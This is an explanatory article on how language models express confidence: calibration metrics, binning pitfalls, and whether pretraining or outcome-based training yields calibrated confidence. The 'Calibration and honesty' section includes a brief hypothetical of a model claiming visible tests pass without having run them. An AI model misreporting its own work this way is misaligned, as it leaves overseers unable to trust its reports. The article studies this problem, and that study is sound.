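# How feedback from outcomes shapes the confidence language models express

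## What confidence, calibration and outcome feedback mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. By producing text, a model can answer a history question, write a program or operate other software. Many of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Users therefore also want the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that an operator who can trust this number can pass doubtful cases to a larger model or to a person, whereas an overconfident model's errors are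 hard to tell from its correct answers.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often its answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Developers can try to calibrate a model by training it on two broad kinds of material. Static text is writing by people or other models, and a model learns from it by predicting each next token. An outcome-linked trace records one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, the calls to outside tools and the results they returned, and labels how the attempt ended. Researchers disagree about whether traces give a model more accurate and more honest confidence than static text does. The question is hard to settle partly because the two kinds of training differ in several respects at once.

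### One coding task, two records

Take the task of writing a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Static text about it might be a forum post:

> Just sort the list and take the middle element: `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`. Works every time.

The advice fails for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. Another user may or may not have corrected it further down the page. A model that trains on the post learns what people write after such a question, including the casual confidence with which they write it.

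An outcome-linked trace for the same task could look like this:

```
Task:          write median(xs)
Reasoning:     sort the list, take the middle element
Tool call:     run the visible tests on version 1
Tool result:   3 of 4 pass; median([1,2,3,4]) gave 3, expected 2.5
Reasoning:     for even lengths, average the two middle elements
Tool call:     run the visible tests on version 2
Tool result:   4 of 4 pass
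Final answer:  version 2, confidence 0.95
Label:         0 (a hidden test failed: median([]) raised an error)
```

The model sees the tool results while it works and can act on them. The label arrives after the attempt ends, and only the training procedure uses it. In this trace, the visible tests passed, but the label marks a failure because the hidden test failed. This single failure doesn't show that 0.95 was poorly calibrated, since about one in twenty answers given at that confidence should fail. If a hundred traces ended at 0.95 and only sixty succeeded, that would show overconfidence.

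Training on the forum post and training on the trace differ in four ways:

1. Whose behaviour the record shows. The post records a stranger's habits. The trace records the slips that this particular model makes with these particular tools.
2. Whether the outcome is known. The post has no label. Static text does contain reports of success and failure (bug trackers are full of them), but they concern other people's attempts and leave open whether the learner itself would succeed.
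3. Which loss the training uses. A loss is the quantity that training pushes down. For static text it measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Traces can feed that same loss, or they can feed reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded attempts more probable.
4. Whether confidence is scored. A training procedure can compare the 0.95 with the label, or it can ignore the number altogether.

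An experiment that changes all four and finds better calibration has not yet shown which of them did the work.

### Supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of chosen examples, each an input with a target output. Yaldiz and colleagues use its simplest form, with multiple-choice questions as inputs and the correct options as targets. The loss is $-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{input})$, which falls as the model puts more probability on the target. Their training does not use the model's own answers, but SFT targets can come from any source, including the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the developer samples solutions from the model, discards the wrong ones and runs SFT on the rest. This keeps the SFT loss but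 draws on the model's own behaviour and known outcomes, and the training set contains no failures.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt each task and rewards it according to an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, named the method, which uses a checking function instead of the learned reward model that earlier work used to imitate human ratings. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the two standard checks, a known answer in mathematics and a test suite in programming. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and many versions subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself. Gains in accuracy can be modest. In *Tulu 3*, with roughly 30,000 checkable prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder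 MATH set, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The reward does not take the model's stated confidence into account. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues observe that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that abstaining ("I don't know") receives the same reward as being wrong. They propose adding a term that scores the stated confidence.

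GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is one algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model makes a group of attempts (64 in that paper), and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the model tries the median task eight times and passes six times, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO uses less memory than older algorithms because it compares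 attempts within the group instead of training a second network to predict rewards. In its outcome-supervised form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt ends with a written confidence of 0.95 and passes, training reinforces that number along with the code, even though the procedure never checks whether the number is accurate.

These methods, and a few mixtures of them, combine the four differences as follows.

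| Training | Whose behaviour | Outcome known? | Loss | Confidence scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on static text | Other people's or models' | No | Next-token | Token probability only |
| SFT on correct answers | The annotator's | The target counts as right; the model's own result goes unchecked | Next-token | Token probability only |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model's own successes | Yes, as a filter | Next-token | Token probability only |
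| RLVR with GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Reward against the group | No |
| RLVR with a confidence term | The model's own | Yes | Reward against the group | Yes, the written number |
| Separate confidence classifier | The model's own | Yes | Prediction of the label | Yes, the classifier's output |

The entries "token probability only" refer to next-token loss, which measures a sort of confidence, the probability the model gave to the target token. It does not compare any number the model writes about itself with the result of an attempt. For the classifier in the bottom row, a baseline, Damani and colleagues collected a model's solutions, labelled each one right or wrong, and trained a second model to predict the label. This baseline shows that outcome feedback on confidence does not require reinforcement learning of the confidence itself.

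### Where the number comes from

Developers estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated samples, or the confidence it states in words. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the literature into these three categories.

Token probability is cheapest, at least for anyone with access to the model's internals. When the answer is a single letter, as in the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, confidence is just the probability of that letter. Longer answers need some way of combining tokens, because the raw product shrinks with every word. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

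$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_{<i})\right)^{1/m}$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the answer. A token probability also reflects wording. A model that wavers between "car" and "automobile" gives each a lower probability although it has no doubt about the object. Reasoning models add a difficulty of their own. By the time such a model writes its final answer it has normally settled on that answer in its reasoning, so, as Damani and colleagues found, the closing tokens come out near certainty whatever doubts came before.

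Agreement among samples, or self-consistency, avoids the wording problem by comparing answers instead of tokens. The developer asks the same question $n$ times and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten yield 0.7. This requires $n$ runs, which is practical for a quiz question but much less so for an agent that works for hours. A model can also be consistently wrong. If nine out of ten attempts at the median function mishandle the empty list in the same way, agreement is 0.9 even though all nine fail.

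Training on outcomes may well change this measure. After reinforcement learning, the *DeepSeekMath* model got more questions right by majority vote over its samples, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. Training had raised the probability of right answers that the model could already produce. A model trained this way would probably also give the same answer more often across samples, whether that answer is right or wrong, though the voting result does not establish this.

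Verbalized confidence is a probability, or a phrase such as "almost certain", that the model writes. It works with any model that can follow the request, including one available only through a text interface. Most set-ups ask for it after the model answers, but *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the model estimates its chance of success before answering. Asking beforehand is more useful for an agent, because someone still has to decide whether to start the job. However, models tend to write the same high number for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of the token probabilities from the same single pass separates their right answers from their wrong ones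 substantially better than the written figure does.

The names of these methods can mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes a confidence digit from 0 to 9. The paper's "token probability" is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and does not use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Its "self-consistency" averages the written confidence of the samples that agree. Both measures combine written confidence with another method, so they are not directly comparable with the plain versions above.

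### Calibration and its scores

Write $q_i$ for the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

$$P(a = 1 \mid q = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence, conf, with its accuracy, acc. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the $n$ answers fall into each bin $B_m$:

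$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is a separate matter: does confidence run higher on right answers than on wrong ones? The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

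$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the confidences counts. Halving every number leaves AUROC where it was.

The Brier score, which lower is better, is sensitive to both properties:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

It belongs to the family of proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule $S$ as proper when a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ can expect no smaller penalty from announcing any other number $q$:

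$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\,S(p, a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\,S(q, a)$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only announcing $p$ minimizes the expected penalty. The Brier score meets this condition. Its expected penalty for announcing $q$ is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which equals $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q - a|$, the expected penalty would be $p + q(1-2p)$, and anyone who believed an answer more likely right than wrong would minimize it by reporting certainty. The other proper rule that matters for language models is the logarithmic score, which is $-\log q$ if the answer is right and $-\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong. For a choice among many options, it becomes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, which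 is the SFT loss. A wrong answer given with full certainty receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, compared with 1 under the Brier score.

### Ten answers, six of them right

These measures can give very different results for the same set of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and only the confidence attached to its answers varies.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
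|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 on the six right answers, 0.95 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1 |

Always saying 0.6 gives an ECE of zero, because the average confidence equals the accuracy. The Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$. Since every answer has the same confidence, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5.

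If five of the answers get 0.8 confidence and four of them are right, and the other five get 0.4 and two are right, ECE stays at zero because each group's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score falls to 0.20. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24$, or about 0.71. A constant confidence of 0.95 would exceed the accuracy by 0.35 and would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

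The forecaster who always says 0.6 and the one who splits the answers get the same ECE, but only the split would help anyone decide which answers to check. A forecaster can get an ECE of zero by knowing only the base rate, the overall share of successes. An agent trained only to reduce calibration error could therefore learn its average success rate and repeat it before every task. For this reason, Yaldiz and colleagues want a histogram of the confidences beside every ECE figure, and they consider a model uncalibrated for practical purposes if its scores cluster tightly.

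The model in the bottom row of the table has the opposite fault. It ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. A user who learned that 0.99 means "right" and 0.95 means "wrong" could always tell which answers were right. This kind of miscalibration is fairly easy to correct after training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable parameter, worked surprisingly well on most of their image and document classifiers. No such adjustment can help a model that always gives 0.95 separate right answers from wrong ones, because it would change every 0.95 to the same new number.

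Real models produce scores like those in these rows. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with a correctness-only reward on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 63.0% correctly. Its written confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed near-certainty every time would get the same scores, since $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$. When the researchers read confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens instead, ECE hardly changed, at 0.36, but AUROC rose to 0.72, so the token probabilities held usable information about which answers were wrong that the written confidence lacked.

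The Brier score can be split in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel give the decomposition meteorologists use, in which the expected score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and when six answers in ten are right it is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Always saying 0.6 has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its score is 0.24. The split into 0.8 and 0.4 has a discrimination of 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.20. Always saying 0.95 has a miscalibration of $0.35^2 = 0.1225$, which raises the score to 0.3625. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives a related split into calibration loss and refinement loss, the error that would remain if the numbers were perfectly calibrated.

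The uncertainty term makes Brier scores misleading when comparing models of different ability. A model that gets 95% of answers right and always says 0.95 scores about 0.05, far better than the split forecaster's 0.20, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE has a similar weakness. For a model that always states 100% confidence, ECE equals the error rate, so it falls as accuracy improves even though the stated confidence remains just as uninformative. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scoring rules can also rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

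### Bins and sample sizes

Another problem with ECE is that it depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, while Yaldiz and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice. Coarse bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, two of which are right, and 0.4 to five others, four of which are right, so it is less accurate when it is more confident. With a separate bin for each confidence value, its ECE is 0.4. With a single bin for all ten answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero.

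Fine bins have a different problem. Each holds few answers, so chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.6 confidence to answers that each have a 60% chance of being right. In a test of ten answers, exactly six are right only about a quarter of the time, and the measured ECE averages 0.12. With a thousand answers, the average drops to about 0.012.

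Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect at realistic scale. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed those of a real image classifier, drew 200 answers at a time, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. Across their simulations, the bias was worst for the best-calibrated models. They also compared which of three repair methods scored best on each measure for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers. A version that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, and adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, did so for seven.

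*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also found that the choice of bin size could reverse the apparent relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that the usual estimator of squared calibration error needs a number of samples proportional to the number of bins, while a version that subtracts the expected bias needs a number proportional only to the square root of the number of bins. Some recent language-model papers have changed their practice, including *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which uses the adaptive bins of Roelofs and colleagues throughout, but many still report plain ECE. Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, and at that size a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE is weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.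 The Brier score needs no bins, which is a good reason to look at it first when a paper reports both.

### Calibration and honesty

A speaker is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and honest if it reports what it believes and what it did. A speaker can be one without the other. Suppose a forecaster privately rates five answers at 0.8 and five at 0.4, but says 0.6 for all ten. If six are correct, its ECE is zero, even though all ten statements misreport its beliefs. Someone who sincerely reports 0.95 confidence but is right six times in ten is honest but badly calibrated.

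Proper scoring rules are designed so that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier, who proposed his score in 1950, wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The guarantee holds for a forecaster who already has a belief, understands the score and wants to minimise the expected penalty. It is less clear what the rules guarantee for a model in training. Training on the score changes both the model's report and whatever it has in place of a belief, so a better score might come from reporting existing information more honestly, from new information, or from giving the same well-chosen confidence every time.

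Researchers use token probabilities, agreement among samples, or patterns in the network's internal activity as stand-ins for a model's belief. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the network contains a signal for calibration and a signal for stated confidence, but that the two point in unrelated directions. If that finding holds up, the written number is not a readout of what the network encodes about its chances of being right. Calling this mismatch a lie would go too far, since it requires no intention to deceive, but it is still a failure to report, and a calibration score computed on the written numbers alone would not reveal it.

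*Position* treats calibration as a kind of self-description, in which the model states how it can be expected to perform and its later behaviour may or may not match. The paper notes that a model could check other claims about itself by running itself again, but needs an outside source of truth to learn whether its answers are right. Outcome labels are an obvious way to supply this, and would help with accuracy about success rates more than with candour.

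A confidence score is even less useful for judging whether the model honestly reported what it did. In the median function example, the model might write "all visible tests pass, confidence 0.95" without having run them. If code of this sort passes the hidden tests 95% of the time, the number is perfectly calibrated even though the statement before it is false. A reward computed from the label and the number would not penalize the false statement. To catch it, someone has to compare what the model wrote with the log of its tool calls.

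## The case that predicting text already calibrates a model

One position in the dispute is that a model becomes calibrated just by learning to predict static text, before anyone grades its attempts, and that later training is more likely to damage this calibration than to improve it. The claim applies only to the probabilities from which the model samples its answers, not to percentages it writes about itself.

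### Why log loss favours calibration

The next-token loss is the logarithmic score, applied to each token in turn. Its sum over a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole passage. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, a model with the lowest possible expected loss would assign the true probabilities. No real model reaches that minimum, so this alone proves little. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) rely on the weaker claim that there is an easy way to lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and that long training should find easy improvements.

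Suppose the training text contains many trivia questions followed by their answers. On one set of these questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, but the favourite matches the text only 60% of the time. If the model cut the 70% to 60% and scaled up the alternatives to fill the gap, its average loss per question would change by

$$-\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right) \approx -0.023$$

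The saving is small, but the model needs no further trivia to collect it, only a rule that turns 70% into 60%.

Static text therefore gives a model more feedback than its lack of labels suggests. When the text includes a question and its answer, the loss compares the model's probabilities with that answer, much as it would with a label. But the answer is what someone wrote, and it may be false. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the models' training text.

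### Grouping answers by meaning

Token probabilities depend on wording, so calibrated tokens do not automatically make calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore add up the probability of all responses with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" for the capital of France. If a function $B$ sorts each response $z$ to a question $x$ into a group, then group $k$ has probability

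$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The researchers estimate a model's confidence by self-consistency. They draw 50 responses from the model's own distribution and group them, using simple text matching for most of the mathematics and a second language model elsewhere. The model's confidence is the probability that a response falls in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right.

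Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that pretraining produces this property has three steps, and they fully prove only the first. This first step is a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the kind in the trivia example would lower its loss. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of each response in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the group's probability, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (Going from 70% to 60% takes a $\tau$ of about −0.44.) A looser version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

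The argument then assumes, following earlier work on classifiers, that pretraining captures every improvement the model could easily have learned. This assumption is fairly modest, since the model can still be far from the best possible predictor. It may also explain why many image classifiers, including those that Guo and colleagues studied, are overconfident while language models fresh from pretraining are not. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas people who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the held-out loss gets worse.

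The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it cannot reweight whole answers directly. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, then of the next. Up to a constant, the adjusted probability of a token is its original probability multiplied by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the response will end in the largest group, given everything written up to and including that token. A model that can compute this chance at every point, starting before it has written anything, can make the correction with little extra machinery. It needs no access to the right answer, only a good idea of what its own answer will be. For the capital of France that is easy. For a word problem with twenty lines of arithmetic, the model usually can't tell where it will end up. The proof establishes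 that the correction is simple to represent, and leaves open whether training finds it.

### Three predictions and 650 tests

The first prediction is that base models, which have had only next-token pretraining, will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. The second is that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can break this calibration if it uses something other than next-token loss. The third is that chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break calibration even in base models.

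Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), with up to 10,000 questions from each. They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

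Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Models below a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and accuracy showed no correlation with calibration error. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't reliably answer, so good calibration here doesn't indicate competence. Earlier studies found that calibration improves with scale, but they measured it on multiple-choice letters.

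With chain of thought, the error of those three Qwen3 base models rose to between 0.202 and 0.230. Base models were underconfident. If 30 of 50 reasoning chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, confidence is 0.6 even though the most common answer is right. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but its share of the samples stayed well below 100%. Anyone using this confidence to decide which answers to check would waste effort on correct answers but miss few errors.

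Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. For Qwen3-8B, the calibration error after post-training ranged from 0.126 to 0.947, depending on the style of answer. An error of 0.947 is possible only if the sampled answers nearly always agree and are nearly always wrong, so problems with the answer format may explain part of it. Post-training also changes the data, the loss and the feedback at once, so comparing models before and after it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

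One study compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a model that had gone through SFT on instructions, and a model that had gone through the same SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one a judge preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the idea that the loss matters, since SFT keeps the next-token loss and DPO doesn't. But DPO also introduced new data, and its labels record preferences rather than the outcomes of attempts, so the result doesn't settle how rewards based only on correctness affect calibration.

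In the most direct test of the mechanism, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. Without using the correct answers, they trained these weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which final answers the model would give across 50 samples. The original model was well calibrated when this was easy to learn, but its calibration error was high in the hard cases, which were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in full sentences. The test could have contradicted the theory but did not, though it covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one dataset.

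### From GPT-4 to newer models

The idea that post-training damages calibration became widely known through OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted the model's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam against its accuracy. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison covered only one model and one question format, and its measure of confidence was based on the probability of a single letter.

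Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the test on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's. They also analysed how the probabilities were distributed, which OpenAI's report had not done. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. They call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence because rescaling can't repair it.

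The usual remedy is to recalibrate a model's probabilities after training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for instance, takes it as established that preference-based post-training shifts those probabilities, and develops a way to recalibrate them afterwards. Such methods need some remaining information about whether an answer is correct, and the token probabilities in the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues still contained some after correctness-only training.

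Post-training doesn't always destroy the calibration a model gains in pretraining. Müller and colleagues found that the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models weighed several options as they reasoned. Their token probabilities stayed spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. By contrast, gpt-oss (from OpenAI) and Magistral (from Mistral) settled on an option early in their reasoning and then gave it almost all the probability. Outsiders can't easily tell which part of post-training harms calibration, because the developers don't disclose their full training procedures.

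### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still make things up. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a calibrated text predictor has to state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in ordinary text. This is different from a model's confidence in its answer to a question.

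The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 posts about such lunches, and 500 of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. About half of all future posts will therefore describe lunches that the model has never seen, and a model that matches the distribution of real text must give about half its probability to unseen lunches too. It has no way to distinguish the lunches that took place from those that didn't, and there are vastly more plausible lunches than real ones, so nearly all of that half goes to fabrications.

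The general bound has the same form and holds for any learning algorithm. With high probability, the rate of false statements is at least the share of once-only facts minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. The bound assumes that no unseen statement is far more probable than the average one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus passes a certain size. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weights on the two main terms varied widely with the model and the data, so the bound doesn't work as a formula for predicting error rates.

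Kalai and Vempala note that their result does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented article titles, since real titles usually appear in many places. It also does not make hallucination inevitable, because a developer can reduce false statements through post-training and accept some miscalibration in return. They read the GPT-4 curves as an example of this tradeoff, but acknowledge that the fit is loose because those curves measure confidence in multiple-choice letters.

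The theorem is compatible with semantic calibration. If you ask a base model fifty times what a stranger had for lunch, its answers should scatter, so its measured confidence will be low, which is appropriate. But someone who asks once sees a single fluent answer, which doesn't show the uncertainty in the model's distribution over answers. The model is also unlikely to add that it doesn't know, because, as Kalai and Vempala observe, people rarely interrupt ordinary text to say so.

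### Long answers, written confidence and tools

Müller and colleagues tested whether any of this still holds when models reason at length. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten responses to each prompt. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the reasoning models averaged more than 4,000 tokens per response. The researchers compared four measures of confidence on the same responses.

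| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | Share of samples that reach the same final answer | Rises with accuracy |
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes a probability after answering | Mostly a few high values, largely unrelated to accuracy |
| P(True) | Probability of the "true" label when the model judges its own answer | Near 1 for many models, whatever the accuracy |
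| Claim-conditioned probability | Product of confidences across the tokens of the response | Near 0 for long responses |

Müller and colleagues conclude that semantic calibration persists through multi-step reasoning, which seems to contradict the chain-of-thought results of Nakkiran and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from how calibration was measured. The benchmark's main comparison is a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the cautious base models on GSM8K could score well on that even though their confidence was too low. The multiple-choice questions also ask for a separate yes-or-no verdict on each of four options, so a model that always said no would be right three times in four. This part of the benchmark includes no base models, so it does not test the log-loss argument on long answers. It does support the claim that agreement among samples remains informative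 after post-training, though measuring agreement takes ten times as much computation as producing a single answer.

The position is weakest for verbalized confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues reasonably leave out of their theory. A written "90%" is text, so next-token training rewards the model for writing the number an author would have written there, and that number reflects what the author knew, not what the model knows. In a comment on *are language models good at making predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user justinpombrio notes that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that imitates them will do the same, which limits how well calibrated its numbers can be. Among the models Müller and colleagues tested, the gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions, but the benchmark can't show why.

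Neither group tested models that use tools, and the theory gives reason to doubt that they would be calibrated too. Its central condition is that the model can foresee the distribution of its own answers, and an agent about to run a search or a test suite can't do that without predicting what the tool will return. Once the result arrives, the rest of the answer may be easy to predict, so the condition may hold again from that point. Even then, the guarantee covers only text like the training text. An agent halfway through a task is continuing a record of its own steps, including its mistakes, and a model that is well calibrated on other people's writing may not be well calibrated on that record.

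## The case that a model must learn from its own results

A second position is that a model can learn when to be confident only from the results of its own attempts. Other people wrote the training text, and when one of them wrote "certainly" or "I think", the phrase reflected what that person knew. A model that copies the phrase doesn't acquire the knowledge behind it.

Suppose an expert says "certainly" with every answer and is right 95% of the time. A student model trains on thousands of these answers and then faces new questions from the same field. It knows the answer to 40% of them and guesses wrongly on the rest, but it writes "certainly" every time, as the expert did. If readers take the word to mean 95%, the student's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.55, and its Brier score is 0.54. Always saying "40%" instead would lower its Brier score to 0.24 but leave its AUROC at 0.5.

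Next-token training doesn't correct this habit, because the loss compares the student's text with the expert's, and the best prediction for the first word is "certainly". More of the expert's answers would strengthen the habit, and would help only to the extent that they also taught the student the missing facts. This is consistent with what Nakkiran and colleagues found about log loss and calibration. If the student were sampled fifty times on a question it can't answer, its answers might well differ, but they would all begin with "certainly".

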